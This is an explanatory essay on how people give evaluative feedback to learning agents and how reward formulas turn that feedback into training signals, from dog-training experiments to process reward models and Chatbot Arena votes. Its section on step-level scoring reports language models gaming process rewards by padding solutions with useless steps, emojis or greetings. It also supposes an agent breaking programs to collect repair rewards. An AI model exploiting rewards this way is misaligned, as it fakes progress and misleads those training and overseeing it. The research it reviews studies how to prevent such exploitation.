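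Many participants also used rewards as hints about what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf, before Sophie had used it. The instructions described the messages as feedback, and the algorithm applied every reward to what Sophie had just done. If Sophie had just turned towards the shelf, a hint about the bowl would have taught Sophie that turning was good.

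### How generous feedback creates a loop

Suppose a dog is one step from the house. Its owner gives 1 for a step forward, −0.5 for a step back and 1 for going inside, which ends the lesson. The dog can go in and collect 1, or it can step back, step forward again and repeat this forever. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards, the loop is worth

$$-0.5 + \gamma - 0.5\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 - \dots = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1 - \gamma^2}.$$

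| Discount factor | Value of looping | Value of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 |

Looping becomes better than finishing at a discount factor of about 0.82. The owner could prevent this by penalizing a step back by 1, the same amount as the reward for a step forward, or by giving reward only at the house. Both changes require the owner to think about the total reward from a sequence of moves, whereas each signal in the original scheme seems sensible on its own.

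Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such loops "positive circuits" and ask whether ordinary trainers create them. They first looked back at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward, including eight whose Tetris agents could barely play.

They then built a model of the feedback from each of the 19 people who had trained the car, and trained new agents on these models with different discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible driving, although the agents collected more predicted reward than agents that ignored the future. Knox and Stone point out that this result is weakened because the original trainers had been watching short-sighted agents and might have taught far-sighted ones differently.

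In a live experiment, people recruited online used two keys, one for reward and one for punishment, to teach a robot the way through a 30-square maze. The shortest route took 19 moves. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, spread over five discount factors from 0 to 1. Agents with a discount factor of 0, which ignored future reward, reached the goal all five times significantly more often than agents with a discount factor of 0.9 or 1. The experiment had too few trainers per group to show whether 0.7 was any worse than 0.

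For 35 of the 42 trainers, the model of their feedback contained at least one loop that gave the agent a net reward on every lap. Within each group, the agents whose trainers gave the highest ratio of reward to punishment never reached the goal. We would expect this if generous feedback trapped the agents in such loops, but not if it simply reflected good performance.

Most trainers in the two most far-sighted groups gave more punishment than reward, so people may partly adapt to an agent that loops. One trainer in the 0.9 group wrote that only the punishment key seemed to work. However, an agent that loops also gives its trainer more behaviour to punish. Half the trainers who mostly punished still created a loop.

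### TAMER's short-sighted solution

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, prevents these loops by ignoring future rewards altogether. Like its successor Deep TAMER, it spreads each signal over the agent's recent moves, which in the maze meant those made between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds before the key press. It then chooses the action $a$ with the highest predicted reward $\hat{R}_H$ in situation $s$:

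$$a = \arg\max_a \hat{R}_H(s,a).$$

This amounts to a discount factor of 0. The dog outside the house compares −0.5 for stepping back with 1 for going in, and goes in. Other researchers had already used lower discount factors when people gave the rewards, apparently without noticing a pattern. Cobot's was 0.7 and Sophie's was 0.75, while discount factors are rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward.

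The disadvantage is that the agent learns which moves the trainer likes but not where they lead. The trainer has to teach every part of the route, and an agent that finds its usual route blocked has no reason to look for another. Knox and Stone therefore tried to keep future rewards in the agent's calculations while removing the loop's advantage. When the robot reached the goal, they returned it to the start and let the algorithm keep counting rewards across the restart, so that finishing no longer ended them. In the dog example, walking forward on every lap would then earn 1 per step, worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ at a discount factor of 0.9, while the loop would still be worth 2.1.

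With this change, agents with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 learned about equally well, but the more far-sighted ones adapted better when the researchers blocked the best route. Then, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the goal, while no agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

This remedy may not scale well. In a 30-square maze, a computer can recalculate the value of every square dozens of times between moves. When Knox and Stone switched to a method that mostly updates squares near the agent, as larger tasks require, the median agent needed 250 moves instead of 70 to reach the goal for the first time. Generous feedback made squares the agent had already visited look better than those it hadn't.

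### Dogs on a garden path

People might create loops because they are generous, or because they don't think of reward as something that adds up. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, designed a task to test the second idea. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and should walk up two squares, then right two squares to a house in the top right corner, keeping out of a garden that fills the other four squares.

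They compared two kinds of learner. A reward-maximizing learner chooses the action with the highest total of present and discounted future feedback. An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about which behaviour, or policy, the teacher has in mind. It starts with a probability for each possible target policy $\pi^*$ and updates it after every signal with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*),$$

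where $h$ is the history so far and $f_i$ is the feedback after action $a_i$ in state $s_i$.

Suppose the dog thinks that "up" and "right" are equally likely to be correct from the first square, and that teachers reward correct moves 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time. One reward for going up raises the probability that "up" is correct to 90%. A second raises it to $0.81/(0.81+0.01)$, or about 99%. After that, this dog learns almost nothing from more biscuits for the same move, so it has no reason to go back for them. A reward-maximizing dog values the tenth biscuit as much as the first, apart from discounting.

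In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each saw 24 dogs make one move apiece, which covered every possible move on the grid. After each move they set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats. Ho and colleagues then checked whether a dog could walk in a circle and receive more reward than punishment overall. They also asked the participants how many praises make up for a scolding, rather than guessing. For example, 25 of the 39 thought that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to nothing.

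By their own judgements, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat (95% confidence interval for the underlying rate, 79% to 98%). In the longest loop the researchers analysed, the dog walks most of the way to the house, turns down through the garden and returns to the start. This loop earned an average total of +1.20, with each move rated on a slider from −1 to 1.

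Fifteen participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the signalling account predicts. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. The remaining eight formed smaller groups. Ho and colleagues had not predicted the second pattern, which doesn't seem to reflect confusion about the task, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned the house when asked what the dog should learn. For many participants, a reward may have meant "you're allowed to be there" rather than "that was the right move." The evidence that people don't treat feedback as income is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one account of what they mean by it.

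The wording of the scale made little difference. In two more groups of 40, 36 people in one group created a loop when every option was physical (from a shock to a biscuit), and 35 in the other did when every option was verbal.

Judging a single move by an unfamiliar dog is an unusual way to teach, so Ho and colleagues next had people train one dog whose improvement was scripted. After two in-game days of perfect performance, the long loop still earned +0.67 on average. In a longer version with seven perfect days, it earned only +0.19, which is not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55). Teachers had reduced their rewards as the dog improved, though they still rewarded correct steps along the path. Long training may therefore weaken some loops without the teacher trying to do so.

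In the last three experiments, with 180 people each, the learners actually learned from the feedback. A third of the participants in each experiment taught one of two signalling learners, and the rest taught one of four reward-maximizing learners. Two experiments used dogs, and the third used a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

All the learners learned to stay mostly on the path, but only the signalling learners reliably reached the goal. The others tended to collect rewards along the path until the day ended. Learners that could plan ahead, and so were better at maximizing reward, were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error. When a learner exploited the rewards for intermediate steps, participants did not reduce those rewards. In the first of these experiments, they gave slightly more to the learners that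 planned ahead.

Reward-maximizing learners could learn the task. In simulations, a teacher that rewarded only arrival at the house, and punished steps backwards or into the garden, eventually taught all six kinds of learner. People didn't teach that way, even when their own method was visibly failing and they believed that a bonus depended on the result.

These experiments involved several hundred people, so the main result is unlikely to be due to chance. Their main limitation is that they all used the same small map. But most trainers also created loops in Knox and Stone's maze, which had a different layout, a robot instead of a dog and a different way of giving feedback.

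### What has to transfer

The finding combines a claim about people with a claim about algorithms, and either could generalize without the other. The first is that people give evaluative feedback as a comment on behaviour, without working out what it adds up to. The second is that a learner that maximizes its total feedback will prolong a task whenever continuing brings more feedback in total than finishing. This second claim follows from arithmetic and holds whether the feedback comes from a dog owner, an annotator or another AI model.

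Ho and colleagues didn't test how people teach something described to them as an AI system, although Sophie and the maze robot come close. Annotators' instructions probably largely determine whether they comment on behaviour or design incentives. An annotator paid to mark each step of a solution as correct or incorrect is by definition commenting on the step, and has no reason to consider what a training algorithm will do with the total. Annotators are also unlikely to design incentives given that dog trainers didn't, even with a bonus at stake.

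Whether this causes trouble for a language model depends on how the developer turns those comments into reward.

When people judge whole answers, as in InstructGPT, the episode ends after a single score, so there is no loop to exploit. Ho and colleagues note that their two accounts of teaching make identical predictions when the learner only chooses one of several actions. RLHF usually treats an answer as this kind of choice. The training would be the same whether an annotator thought of a ranking as a comment or as a prize.

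The tendency to give mostly positive feedback also stops mattering, because annotators rank answers and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. A reward model can still overrate long answers, and training will then produce longer ones. But this is an error in a single score, and the model can't earn the same reward again by extending the answer.

### When every step earns a score

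The problem can return when developers score each step of a model's work. Language models often solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning, and a process reward model is a second model that estimates whether each step is correct. Unlike a single score for the final answer, it can show where a solution went wrong. The best-known collection of human judgements of such steps, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on solutions to 12,000 problems.

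Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report the closest match to the dog's loop in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition-style mathematics. Rewarding only correct final answers raised its accuracy from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the sum of the step scores to that reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and later got worse.

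The model had learned to write many useless steps. In one solution it began with vague but acceptable ones, such as "Understand pattern", and ended with steps that were just a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave these poor steps low scores, some only 0.12 or 0.13, but any positive score still adds to the reward. Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and step scores a weight of 1, so if later steps count in full, 42 steps scored at 0.12 add more reward than a correct answer.

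A model that keeps adding steps to a written solution has the same incentive as the dog that keeps returning to a square it has already visited, because each extra step earns reward and finishing ends the reward. The model's behaviour isn't strictly a loop, since every new step makes the solution longer and the model is never in quite the same state twice.

In that experiment, software generated the step labels by checking whether solutions could still reach the right answer, so the result supports the claim about algorithms but provides no evidence about people. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their process reward model on human labels from PRM800K and used it to train three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

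When Cheng and colleagues summed the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By the 80th update, the average score of one of the 7-billion-parameter models on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. They describe the resulting behaviour as "only thinking, not solving". Steps that set out an approach scored well, while attempts to carry it out contained errors and lost points, so the model learned to describe approaches without carrying them out.

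Their alternative is to judge a solution by its worst step. If step $t$ has score $r_t$ and the solution has $n$ steps, the return for every step up to and including the worst one is

$$G_t = \min(r_t, \dots, r_n),$$

and steps after the worst one get zero. Extra steps can't raise a minimum. With the same process reward model, this version reached an average of 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding correct final answers alone.

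Cheng and colleagues took the idea from how developers already used process reward models to choose among finished solutions. Developers usually rank each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can spoil a proof. This in effect treats the scores as comments on the solution. Adding up the scores during training treats them as rewards to accumulate, and the same scores then do harm. Ho and colleagues' two kinds of learner differ in a similar way, although taking a minimum is much cruder than reasoning about what a teacher wants.

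Gao and colleagues tried two other remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and sets anything above zero to zero, so good steps get zero and bad steps get a negative score. Delta gives each step the difference between its score and the next step's. When summed, these differences cancel, leaving only the first step's score, however long the solution becomes. With both remedies, accuracy was 31.4%, less than one percentage point above training on final answers alone. The remedies clearly prevented the collapse, but the evidence that step scores then added anything useful is weak.

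A model can also exploit an average by adding steps, even though an average doesn't automatically grow with length. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) made 40% of the reward depend on the proportion of steps that a process reward model marked correct, and the model learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. Splitting raises the score because a solution with one error is 80% correct if it has five steps and 95% correct if it has 20.

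The effect of padding on each method is easy to calculate. Take a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and add ten correct but pointless steps that score 0.9 each:

| How the step scores are combined | Original solution | With ten pointless steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.1 | 11.1 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

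Rahman and colleagues also saw the opposite problem. When they divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its entire solution into one step. Their most accurate version applied a verdict on the whole solution only to the steps whose own marks agreed with it, without adding step scores to the reward. Correct steps in a failed solution therefore weren't penalized. This version averaged 44.0% on three tests, compared with 41.1% for the overall verdict alone. The gap is small, since about three more correct answers across the two 30-problem tests would account for it.

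The sign of the scores matters as much as the way developers combine them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, gives the reward for a step as the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an extra step can't add to the total, though the textbook doesn't discuss padding in this connection. These rewards would instead favor stopping early. Knox and Stone rejected all-negative feedback for their maze robot for a related reason. It works only if every way of ending the task is good.

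More recent methods are designed to reward only progress. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewards a step if it makes the model more confident of the correct answer than it was after any earlier step. Similarly, the dog would get a biscuit only when it got closer to the house than ever before, so it would earn nothing for retracing its steps. This method needs a known answer, so developers can't use it for much of the work where they most need human judgement.

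Rewarding visible reasoning doesn't always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a model that received a bonus of 3 for writing at least three lines of reasoning. It wrote about six lines on average, and its correct solutions had more lines, and more arithmetic per line, than its incorrect ones. But lines beyond the third did not increase the bonus, so the result is consistent with the view that rewards encourage padding when they accumulate.

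Limiting the total doesn't correct mistakes in the scores. Even with the minimum, Cheng and colleagues' model eventually learned to reply with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", which the process reward model rated highly because its scores didn't account for the fact that nothing else would follow. Including known answers for a tenth of the problems largely prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. Step scores can also fail when the model doesn't exploit them. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many kinds of process reward it tried with three sizes of model helped.

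These training experiments all use problems with checkable answers, and the models in which summing rewards caused padding or collapse had at most 7 billion parameters. A larger model would have the same incentive and might learn to exploit the reward sooner, though its developers might also have a better process reward model. Some developers avoid the issue by rewarding only the final result. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in developing its reasoning model R1.

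The dog's situation could recur more exactly in AI agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. Unlike a written solution, a computer can return to an earlier state. An agent can break a program and repair it, or close a file and open it again. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method that gives multi-step agents a separate rubric and reward for each step. If a judge rewards every repair and the developer sums the rewards, the agent can increase its total reward by breaking the program again whenever the penalty for the damage is smaller than the discounted reward for the next repair.

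## Feedback that depends on what the teacher expects of the learner

If people use rewards to comment on behaviour, they need a standard to judge it by. A dog trainer might compare each step with the best possible route, or with what that dog usually does. A trainer who judges by the dog's usual behaviour could reward a clumsy dog for a step that would earn a well-trained dog a scolding. TAMER assumes that the trainer's standard stays the same. If it changes, the same reward value means different things at different stages of training, and people who have watched chatbots improve for years may have changed their standards a great deal.

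### One step by three dogs

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to teach a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain green squares. They told participants that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest route that avoided the green. After each step, participants gave feedback with a slider much like the one Ho and colleagues used, ranging from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

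The dog actually followed a script. For two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third round it always took the detour. All the participants therefore rated the same first step:

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog seems to improve | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright, so the dog seems steady | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
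| Good, so the dog seems to get worse | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People who saw the dog improve gave significantly higher ratings than the other two groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, but the test statistics and standard deviations are consistent with roughly 15 to 20 people per group. In groups that small, a difference has to be about 0.8 standard deviations to be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The observed gaps of 1.0 and 1.2 therefore probably overestimate the true differences, though their direction is more trustworthy. It's also less certain that people rated the improving dog's step positively on average, because that result relies on a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

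In earlier experiments, trainers gave less feedback as training went on, which could mean that they adjusted to a better learner or got tired. Fatigue can't explain what MacGlashan and colleagues found, since everyone was at the same point in the session, but a contrast effect might. A mediocre step may look better after two bad rounds, no matter which dog took the bad steps. If so, watching a different dog misbehave would have had the same effect, but they didn't test this.

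People may also have been responding to whether the dog seemed to listen. A bad dog that takes the detour in round three appears to have learned from its punishments. An alright dog that takes it for the third time appears to have ignored them, which would explain why the steady dog got the lowest ratings.

The teacher's own ability seems a less likely standard for feedback. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people tried to solve puzzles from the card game Set and then scored a robot's attempts at the same puzzles. They failed to solve 173 of the 288 puzzles in time, but their scores for the robot barely correlated with how hard they had found the puzzle ($r = 0.01$).

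Teachers' expectations can affect what kind of feedback they give, as well as whether it is positive or negative. According to *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, people who teach social norms to a simulated robot decide whether to instruct or evaluate it based partly on how expert it seems. Annotators who only rank answers don't have that choice.

### The advantage function and COACH

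MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage function. For an agent with policy $\pi$, it is

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if it follows its policy from $s$ onwards. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than what the agent would normally do.

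Suppose that choosing a route is a single decision, and that crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. For a dog that always crosses the green, $V$ is 0 and the detour has an advantage of 6. The detour's advantage is 0 for a dog that always takes it, and −4 for a dog that always takes the best route. If the first dog starts taking the detour half the time, $V$ rises to 3 and the detour's advantage falls to 3. Praise for the detour should therefore shrink as the dog adopts it, and turn into criticism once the dog has learned a better route. Professional animal trainers learn to give feedback this way.

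The theory predicts the difference between the improving dog and the others, but it doesn't fit the steady dog, which should have earned about 0 and got −18.3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends the approach, treats human feedback as an unbiased estimate of the advantage. The experiment supports the weaker claim that people give more credit for improvement.

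COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses the feedback $f$ to adjust the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each adjustment. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Suppose a dog chooses between two routes and currently takes the detour 20% of the time. Each route has a preference number, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities. With $f = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the preference for the detour rises by $0.1 \times 5 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.4$ and the preference for the other route falls by the same amount. The dog then takes the detour about 36% of the time.

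This works because standard policy-gradient algorithms make the same adjustment with $Q^\pi(s,a)$ in place of $f$. Subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the action from $Q^\pi(s,a)$ leaves the average adjustment unchanged, so the trainer can supply advantages instead. When the trainer gives no feedback, $f$ is zero and the algorithm makes no adjustment.

Under TAMER, by contrast, a reward can make the rewarded action less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues used many quick rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, got a single reward, and then moved forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a low score compared with the earlier burst, so its estimate for staying still fell. Under COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

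In simulations with advantage feedback, COACH did best, while 29% of TAMER's runs never reached the goal reliably in 100 attempts. TAMER did slightly better than COACH when the simulated trainer simply rewarded correct actions, so which method works better with people depends on how they teach. The robot demonstration doesn't show how people usually teach, because the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the strategies COACH supports.

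Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can also settle on the wrong behaviour. COACH has no discount factor, so it weights an adjustment at the tenth move the same as one at the first. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. If the trainer's discount factor is 0.5, left is worth 9 and the agent should go right. But if the trainer gives these rewards as feedback, COACH goes left because it compares 14 with 10.

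Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies each adjustment by $\gamma^t$ at step $t$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \gamma^t f_{t+1} \sum_{k=0}^{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k).$$

The sum gives every earlier move in the episode full credit for the latest feedback, whereas in COACH that credit fades. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges whether the trainer's feedback is an immediate reward, a judgment of whether the action was correct, or an advantage. Their abstract says the original COACH can fail in all three cases, but in the paper they accept that it should converge with advantage feedback. The proofs require a consistent trainer and guarantee only a policy that small changes won't improve, which may not be the best one.

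### What a comparison cancels

An annotator who compares two answers to the same prompt applies the same expectations to both, so the baseline drops out:

$$A^\pi(s,a_1) - A^\pi(s,a_2) = Q^\pi(s,a_1) - Q^\pi(s,a_2).$$

In the dog example, the detour beats the green route by 6 whether $V$ is 0, 6 or 10, because $V$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for training robots from unreliable comparisons, uses this cancellation to simplify its preference model. The Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF also depends only on the gap between two scores, so RLHF largely avoids the problem COACH was designed to solve, even if annotators' standards change.

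Software then compares each answer with the model's usual behaviour, as MacGlashan and colleagues thought people did in their heads, so annotators don't need to know how good the current model is. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that common training algorithms subtract the model's expected reward on a prompt from the reward for an answer. One of them, group relative policy optimisation, estimates this difference, called the advantage, by scoring several answers to the same prompt and comparing each score with the average. If the scores are 2, 4 and 6, the first answer is 2 below average, the second is average and the third is 2 above.

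When users rate answers one at a time, their expectations still affect the ratings. Suppose they rate each answer by its quality minus the quality they expect. If they expect 3 one year, an answer of quality 6 gets +3. If they expect 6 a year later, an answer of quality 8 gets only +2. A reward model trained on both years' ratings could learn to score the worse answer higher. Thumbs up, thumbs down and satisfaction scores all carry this risk.

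### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The website Chatbot Arena provides an unusually direct test because it collects both kinds of judgement. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed.

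For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs appeared often in both years, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of decisive votes didn't change (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). People became harder to satisfy without changing their judgment of which answer was better, as the algebra suggests.

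Individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the rise didn't come only from fussier people joining the site, though Chen and colleagues could identify voters only by internet address. The later new voters joined, the harsher they were from their first vote. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, because it remained after the researchers controlled for language, length and several measures of difficulty, and it also appeared on easy English prompts. However, the data don't include the text of the prompts, so harder prompts can't be fully ruled out.

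This goes beyond what the advantage function predicts. An unchanged model has an unchanged policy, so feedback relative to that policy should stay the same. The voters also didn't know which models they were judging, so their standard seems to have shifted with AI models in general. This is closer to what psychologists call adaptation, in which people judge each new thing against a running average of their experience.

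Immediate contrast doesn't seem to be the cause, since voters weren't harsher after the site happened to show them a strong model. This weakens the contrast explanation for the dog experiment a little, although voting on one unrelated prompt is a much weaker cue than two rounds with the same dog.

Developers can correct for the drift if they keep some old models in the test. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's harshness from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether people's standards have kept pace with models since then.

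Higher expectations can also raise ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six language models and described it as better than it was, worse than it was, or accurately. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read the unflattering one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close. The quality of the work depended on the actual model, not the description.

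These results are compatible with the Chatbot Arena findings because the questions differ. Someone rating a model's intelligence after three tasks can reasonably give some weight to what they heard about it beforehand, whereas someone deciding whether an answer is good enough compares it with a standard, and judges it more harshly when the standard is higher. Even in this study, people who expected too much lowered their ratings with use, and those who expected too little raised them.

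Morabito and colleagues conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as they measure the models. Their experiment doesn't support this for blind comparisons, since each participant used only one model and thought they knew which one it was.

### Beliefs about what the agent will do next

When the baseline cancels in a comparison, a judge still has to predict how the agent will behave after the action, because $Q^\pi(s,a)$ includes what happens from then on.

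Suppose a self-driving car is behind a slow vehicle. Overtaking is worth 10 if it goes well and −50 if the car crashes, while waiting is worth 4. With a 1% chance of a crash, overtaking is worth $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 50 = 9.4$ on average, so overtaking is better. With a 20% chance, it is worth −2 on average, so waiting is better. Two people with identical values will disagree about whether to overtake if one thinks the chance of a crash is above 10% and the other thinks it is below.

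*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) builds the judge's expectations of the agent into a preference model, replacing the agent's real policy with the policy the judge believes it will have after training. The better-known regret model instead assumes that judges have an ideal agent in mind.

One experiment tested whether beliefs about the learner affect feedback by showing some participants a video of a car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, quickly in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crash leaned further towards the cautious clips than those who had seen the good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen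 the crash would have the more cautious preferences about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. A control group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either group.

The evidence is only suggestive. The study recruited 259 people but analysed only 138, and it kept only answers given with extreme confidence. Watching a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general. Participants who saw the crash did write less favourably about the car's skills, which shows that their beliefs about the car changed, but not that those beliefs caused their choices.

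A simulation shows how a judge's mistaken beliefs about a learner could make feedback less useful. Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with dangerous cliffs, using artificial preferences from a judge who assumed that some share of its moves would be random. When the agent made no random moves, it earned 7.92 on average with a judge who assumed none and 1.71 with one who assumed 30%. When half its moves were random, it did better with a judge who assumed this (−7.36) than with one who assumed none (−8.45). But when 10% of its moves were random, it did better with a judge who assumed none (3.11) than with one who correctly assumed 10% (1.47).

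Annotators' expectations of an AI system are more likely to affect their feedback when they judge part of a long task than when they compare two complete chatbot answers, because complete answers leave no later moves to predict. For example, an AI agent that edits a live database directly may look efficient to someone who trusts it and reckless to someone who doesn't. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing annotators how the current agent behaves before they judge it. The examples need to be representative, because a developer could steer annotators' choices by selecting which ones they see.

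### Users and an agent that adapt to each other

In most of these experiments, either the learner or the teacher stayed the same. In Suhr and Artzi's *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022), both could change. The study used CerealBar, a game in which two players collect matching cards in a simulated 3D world. A person typed instructions and pressed buttons to mark good and bad behaviour as an agent carried them out. The researchers retrained the agent after each of 11 rounds, which together produced 46,573 instructions.

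The share of instructions that the agent followed correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. To find out how much of this gain came from the users, Suhr and Artzi then randomly assigned people to play with either the first agent or the final one, without telling them which. The first agent now scored 70.4% and the final one 83.6%. Changes in the users had therefore added 3.7 points, about a fifth of the total gain. Over the rounds, users had written more instructions that involved just one card and fewer that involved several, which were harder to follow.

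As the agent improved, the share of its actions that earned positive feedback rose from 44.9% to 60.3%, while the negative share fell from 10.1% to 4.7%. If people's feedback had closely followed the advantage function, praise should have become rarer. Perhaps success never became routine, since each instruction set a new task. The agent learned well from an algorithm that counted feedback as +1 or −1 and did not adjust for changing expectations.

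Retesting an old model is useful for frontier systems too, because changes in users can raise or lower its results. CerealBar's first agent did better later on because people had learned how to instruct it, whereas users on Chatbot Arena came to judge unchanged models more harshly. A developer who compares a new model's ratings with its predecessor's from a year earlier could therefore overestimate or underestimate the improvement. Testing both models at the same time, with users who don't know which is which, avoids most of the problem.

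## What a choice between two behaviours reveals

Asking people to compare two answers cancels out their changing standards, but a developer still needs a formula, the preference model, to interpret their choices. If an agent trained on people's choices between pairs of behaviours becomes capable, those choices were enough to train it. This success is only weak evidence that the formula describes how people choose, because training can succeed with a formula that describes people badly.

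### Training robots and game players from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the score. Instead, a person watched pairs of clips of the agent, each clip one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that it was impossible to tell. A reward model learned to predict these choices while the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward, and the person kept comparing new clips as the agent improved.

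Most of the judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They took three to five seconds per pair. Each robot task used 700 comparisons and each Atari game 5,500, so judging each one took between half an hour and five hours. One of the researchers did the judging for two of the robot tasks.

To measure how much human error affected the results, Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, human comparisons were typically between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones. People did better than the simulated judge with a robot called Ant, apparently because they were instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright. On most of the Atari games, human comparisons did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse.

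Qbert and Enduro were exceptions, in opposite directions. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, it beat a standard algorithm that learned from the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the score counted only successful passes.

Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so the ranking on any one game could be due to chance. The pattern across 15 tasks is more reliable. The study also shows that a simulated robot can learn to do backflips, for which nobody had written a score, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in under an hour.

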